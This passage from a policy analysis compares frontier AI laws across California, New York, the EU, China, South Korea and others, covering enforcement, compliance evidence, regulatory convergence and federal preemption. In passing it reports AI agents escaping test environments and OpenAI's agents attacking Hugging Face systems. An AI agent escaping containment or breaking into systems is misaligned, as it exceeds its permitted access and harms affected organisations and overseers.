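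Evidence on the other side comes from a 2025 CAC campaign against misuse of AI. In June, the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and small programs that run inside other apps. China doesn't have 3,500 large AI companies, so many of these products must have come from small developers. But the total combines very different cases, and the removal of a crude app for making fake nude images is weak evidence of how officials treat a promising start-up that files its paperwork late.

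To test properly whether China favours small companies, researchers would need a list of violations, including those that officials decided not to punish, and the size of each company. They could then compare how officials treated large and small companies for the same offence. The CAC doesn't publish such a list, so the claim of favouritism is plausible but unproven. There is even less evidence for the stronger claim that China's enforcement is arbitrary.

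OpenAI has made a similar accusation against California, complaining that it was singled out. Agents from Anthropic also escaped test environments in 2026, and Bonta has not sued Anthropic. He could answer that the Hugging Face attack was much more serious, or that he is still monitoring the rest of the industry, as his office said in October. Every regulator has to choose its cases. A choice is unfair when it treats similar conduct differently without a good reason, but outsiders usually know too little about the cases officials didn't bring to judge whether that happened.

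### Do companies comply?

There is little independent evidence about whether companies comply with the frontier laws, partly because so many of the documents and incident reports are confidential. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company follows it.

A separate California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs although the state had not yet enforced the law, while xAI sued to block it. Companies sometimes comply, then, without a threat of immediate punishment. But a posted summary may be too vague to be useful, and xAI's argument that such laws violate free speech and expose trade secrets could be used against other transparency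 rules.

European evidence mostly measures how ready companies were for the rules before they took effect. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only a minority marked their images adequately. The EU's marking duty had not yet started, so the other companies weren't breaking it. Repeating the study now would show whether the law changed how companies mark images.

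The most useful American evidence comes from a New York City law that requires employers to publish bias audits of their AI hiring tools. The law doesn't address dual-use risks, but it has been in force long enough to study. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (fewer than 5%). They did not conclude that the other 373 had broken the law, because an employer might not use a covered tool, and the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide that their tools aren't covered.

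The state's comptroller later checked how well the city was enforcing that law. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Frontier AI is probably harder to police than hiring software, because much of the risk arises inside the laboratory. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, so heavier fines wouldn't have helped, though better monitoring might have. Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to decide, among other things, how officials should sort through incident reports, but even a good sorting system won't help with important incidents that are never reported.

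The lack of cases may also reflect how new the laws are. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission announced its first fine under it, €120 million against X, in December 2025. If enforcement against general-purpose models takes as long, the first fine might not come until late 2028. There are also very few frontier developers, so even a strict regulator with full knowledge of the industry might bring only one or two cases a year.

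Different evidence would support each of these explanations. If companies are complying, outside testers who choose models and documents at random should find few problems. If detection is weak, they should find many more than the regulator has, as the comptroller did. If the laws are merely new, cases should start to appear as the first investigations finish. California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will give outsiders a little evidence, but it will contain only what companies and members of the public chose to report.

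## Why do the laws converge in some places and diverge in others?

Laws on frontier AI are similar partly because legislators have copied each other and the same experts and companies advised several governments. The EU's AI Act has had some influence abroad, but less than its supporters expected, and the most widely copied compute threshold is American. The differences are harder to explain. Industry, political values, older institutions and federalism probably all matter, but each explanation fails in at least one important case.

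### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford used the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to places where the EU has no power to impose them. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies change the products they sell outside the EU to match EU rules. In the *de jure* form, other governments pass similar laws. The first can lead to the second. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a global company that complies with the strictest rules it faces and then lobbies other governments to adopt them, because it has already paid to comply and the cost is a barrier to competitors.

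Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that both forms were likely for parts of the AI Act, and that large American technology companies were the most likely to change their products. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation", as quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*.

The best evidence that companies are following the Act voluntarily comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, which Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports for Euronews. Of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That sounds like a lot, but only 13% of the companies have any AI governance framework, and only 53% of those cite the Act. The number of non-EU companies citing it is therefore about

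2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96,

or 3% of the sample. Many of the 96 may also have no choice. The article's introduction says that they have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the article later explains that the Act covers foreign companies whose AI people use in the EU. An American company that complies because it has customers in Germany is obeying the law that applies to it. To show a Brussels effect, researchers would have to find it giving customers in Brazil or Texas the same protection.

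*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found little sign of the Act in chatbot companies' privacy policies. Only the French developer Mistral mentioned it explicitly, although the policies still used terms from the EU's older data-protection law, the GDPR. This is weak evidence about dual-use risks, because a company is unlikely to describe its tests for biological weapons in a privacy policy.

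Whether EU rules spread through companies may depend on what the rules require. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing arguments from other researchers. The first is that companies can limit compliance to one market more easily with AI rules than with the GDPR. Companies rebuilt their data systems for the GDPR and had little reason to keep a weaker version for other countries, whereas an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market would cost too much.

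Both arguments can be right, each about different duties. A developer that trains a model to refuse requests for help with pathogens will probably sell that model worldwide, but it has much less reason to send its European safety report to officials in Canada.

The *de jure* effect has been modest. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed two AI laws resembling the EU's and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill later stalled. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, India sees the AI Act, particularly its approach to risk, as a source of inspiration, while some South African civil society groups are wary of copying European digital rules uncritically. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that countries that adopt EU rules often do so because of the EU's power rather than because they agree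 with its values.

### Did the rules grow up together?

CSIS doubts that the Brussels effect explains why frontier AI rules are so similar. It argues that the rules developed in parallel between late 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people working on them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, publicly supported California's SB 1047 and, soon after the governor vetoed it, began leading work on risk mitigation for the EU Code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani was a vice chair of the Code's working group on transparency and co-wrote the California report that influenced SB 53. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on most of the texts. Many of the same campaign groups also took part, some funded by the same donors.

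The duty to have a safety framework may have spread from companies to governments, which fits the dates better than a simple story of European influence. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, more than a year before the EU published its Code or California passed SB 53. This could also explain why the duty met less resistance than shutdown duties or compulsory audits, which would have required companies to do something new.

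But the involvement of the same people doesn't show whose ideas prevailed. Bengio could have brought European ideas to California or Californian ideas to Europe. CSIS also has a reason to play down the EU's role, because it wants the US government to build on the state laws and urges it not to see them as imported European rules. Researchers could test the argument by comparing successive drafts with the comments that companies and experts submitted. A phrase that appeared in a company's letter in March and in two governments' drafts in June would be much better evidence of influence than a shared adviser.

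Governments can also reach the same answer independently. The University of Turku points out that the EU, China and several American states have all adopted or proposed labels for AI-generated content. China's rules took effect first, but the European Commission had proposed a similar duty in 2021. Labelling is also an obvious response to deepfakes, so one government could adopt it without copying another.

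### Two tests

The compute thresholds and the EU's risk tiers provide a rough test, because the Brussels effect makes a clear prediction about each.

| Case | What copying the EU would produce | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in American state laws | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ |
| Threshold in South Korea | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ |
| Risk tiers in South Korea | Strict duties for high-risk uses, with large fines | Extra duties for "high-impact" uses, with small fines |
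| Risk tiers in Japan | Strict duties for high-risk uses, with large fines | No binding tiers and no fines for companies |
| Risk tiers in Vietnam | Several tiers with different duties | Three tiers |

The training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in President Biden's order of October 2023. State legislators then used it in SB 1047 and the state laws that followed, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan used it again in the July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act. The threshold remained in use after the order was revoked, so legal pressure can't explain why it persisted. CSIS says that EU negotiators also used the American figure as a benchmark, although they chose a threshold ten times lower.

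South Korea's choice is especially informative because people often compare its law to the EU's. Its officials had both figures available and chose the American one. They may have copied it, but they may also have preferred a high threshold because it would spare Korean companies. According to Schwab and colleagues, even Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere fall below 10²⁶. The shared number is also weak evidence of copying because anyone choosing a power of ten for frontier models had only two or three sensible options.

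The evidence on risk tiers is more favourable to the EU. Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026 (Arab News, *Brave new world*, 2026), and Intelligibberish's *International AI Regulation Tracker* (2026) describes its three tiers as similar to the EU's. South Korea also regulates some uses more strictly than others, but Cooley notes that its Act sets only high-level requirements and leaves the technical details to government decrees. Japan did not copy the EU's tiers.

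Other jurisdictions therefore seem to have copied the way the EU organises its law more than the strict duties in it. Schwab and colleagues found a similar pattern in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which include the EU but not the US or China. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were binding, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models. Governments can adopt the language of AI safety fairly easily if they leave out the duties.

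### Four explanations for the differences

A government that wants a strong AI industry has a reason to regulate it lightly. South Korea hopes its Act will help it become a global AI power (Mulrenan, 2026, *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*). The University of Turku links the EU's recent changes to the needs of the bloc's small companies and start-ups. Kenya and Nigeria have no frontier developer to protect, and Schwab and colleagues found that both countries are drafting some of the most demanding duties for developers.

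California is the best counterexample, since it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta but was the first American state to regulate frontier models. Its law is fairly mild, so the industry may have had more influence on what the law contains than on whether it passed.

Chun and colleagues attribute some of the differences to how much a society trusts central government. This explanation fits China's approval system but not Singapore, which has a powerful central government and relies largely on voluntary guidance for AI. It may not fit the United States either. The Elcano Royal Institute cites opinion polls suggesting that Americans support the EU's AI Act and similar legislation at home. If so, Congress and lobbying may explain the lack of a federal law better than public opinion does.

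**Existing institutions.** Governments often give new problems to the officials they already have. About four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had powers older than general-purpose AI, and incident reports usually follow channels created for other purposes. A bank might have to tell its regulator that a chatbot failed, while the company that trained the model doesn't have to tell anyone. The prohibitions concern what people do with AI almost four times as often as what a model can do, so officials may have to wait until someone misuses a model before they can act.

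The EU is the main exception. Older institutions make some choices easier without ruling out others. The EU had long regulated products through national authorities, but it set up a new AI Office and gave the Commission direct power over general-purpose models.

American states can write their own AI laws because Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. But federalism doesn't have to produce a patchwork of laws. The EU's member countries have far more independence than American states, yet they share one AI Act.

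American state laws on frontier models also vary less than one might expect from fifty legislatures. CSIS describes a possible "lock-in effect", in which SB 53 became the standard and bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. Illinois partly resisted this trend by keeping compulsory audits.

None of these explanations easily accounts for sudden changes within one country. American institutions and values were much the same in March and June 2026, but White House policy shifted in between, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Governor Newsom's renewed interest in a shutdown duty likewise followed the break-ins by AI agents. Some differences between countries may reflect which governments have recently been alarmed.

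### How state laws make room for federal ones

California, New York and Illinois all expected that Congress or a federal agency might eventually regulate frontier AI. Their laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of certain state rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains how this works:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's rules or stricter.
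2. The developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats the developer as complying with the matching state rules for as long as it meets the federal standard. If it breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

Only Illinois extends this beyond incident reporting.

If a federal rule gave developers ten days to report an incident, California could accept it because its own ordinary deadline is 15 days, but New York would probably refuse because its deadline is 72 hours. A developer might then follow the federal rule in California and the state rule in New York.

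These clauses may also help the state laws survive in court. Under implied preemption, a federal law can override a state law without saying so, for example when a company can't obey both. If the state already accepts compliance with the federal rule, a company will find it harder to argue that the two conflict. But the clauses wouldn't protect the state laws if Congress expressly barred states from regulating the subject.

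### Federal override in December 2026

No federal statute overrides the state frontier AI laws, despite several attempts. CSIS and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describe the main attempts.

| Attempt | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | 2025 | Congress dropped it |
| Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | In force, but does not itself cancel state laws |
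| White House legislative framework | March 2026 | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft with a three-year override of state laws on AI development |
| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | July 2026 | Still a proposal in late November |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | November revision would keep stronger state laws |

On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department set up the task force that the executive order called for, but the Commerce Department missed its deadline to identify "onerous" state laws and still had not published its evaluation in late June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that this threat persuaded Virginia's legislators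 to hold back, although the number of AI bills across the states kept rising.

Lawsuits can influence AI laws before a court rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any ruling. Businesses had also complained about the old law, so the suits may not have been the main reason for the change.

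Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that neither the president nor the Federal Trade Commission can override state law on their own authority. The Commission argues that some state laws conflict with existing federal law, but whether they do is for the courts to decide.

In Congress, the disagreement is now largely about how much state law to override. Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought it would override so much state law that the draft was harmful overall. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had left House committees, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

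Trahan's November revision proposes "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and states can go further, but it may be hard to decide which law goes further. Her office's summary of the July bill lists the theft of model weights as an incident and doesn't mention any need for injury. New York generally counts a theft only if someone dies or is hurt, but it gives companies just 72 hours to report. If a federal law covered more incidents and allowed more time, New York's law would have a stricter deadline but cover less.

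Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. President Trump can still veto a bill that leaves states more power than he wants.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this.

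The United States and China don't need similar laws to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which makes it easier to agree on than a common standard. The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers and Chinese officials needed to know quickly that it wasn't a deliberate attack. But the two governments would have to agree on what to report, and even California and the EU define an incident differently.

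### What different rules cost

Supporters of a single federal standard say it would save companies from complying with many different laws, while opponents fear losing state protections before Congress has replaced them, as eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* explains. There is little measured evidence on how much the differences between laws cost.

The cost of complying with different laws probably depends on whether the rules conflict or merely differ. A developer can meet the ordinary deadlines in California, New York and Illinois by reporting every incident within 72 hours, so those differences should be fairly cheap to manage. Changing the product is more expensive. For example, a chatbot for the Chinese public must avoid political content that customers elsewhere may expect it to discuss. Companies can also delay a release in one market, as Apple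 did with Siri AI in the EU, according to eWeek. A delay also disadvantages customers, although it could protect them if the product turned out to be unsafe.

Similar laws aren't always safer, because they can share the same gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which found that neither law requires near misses to be reported or provides a way to combine related incidents that are too small to count on their own. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the jurisdictions they studied. If criminals used one model for small attacks in ten countries, each attack might fall below the local threshold, and every government could miss the pattern.

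Differences between laws can also help governments learn what works. For example, Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California won't. Researchers would learn more by comparing the same developers before and after the audits begin than by comparing the two states, because mostly the same companies operate in both, and an audit for Illinois could improve a developer's practices everywhere.
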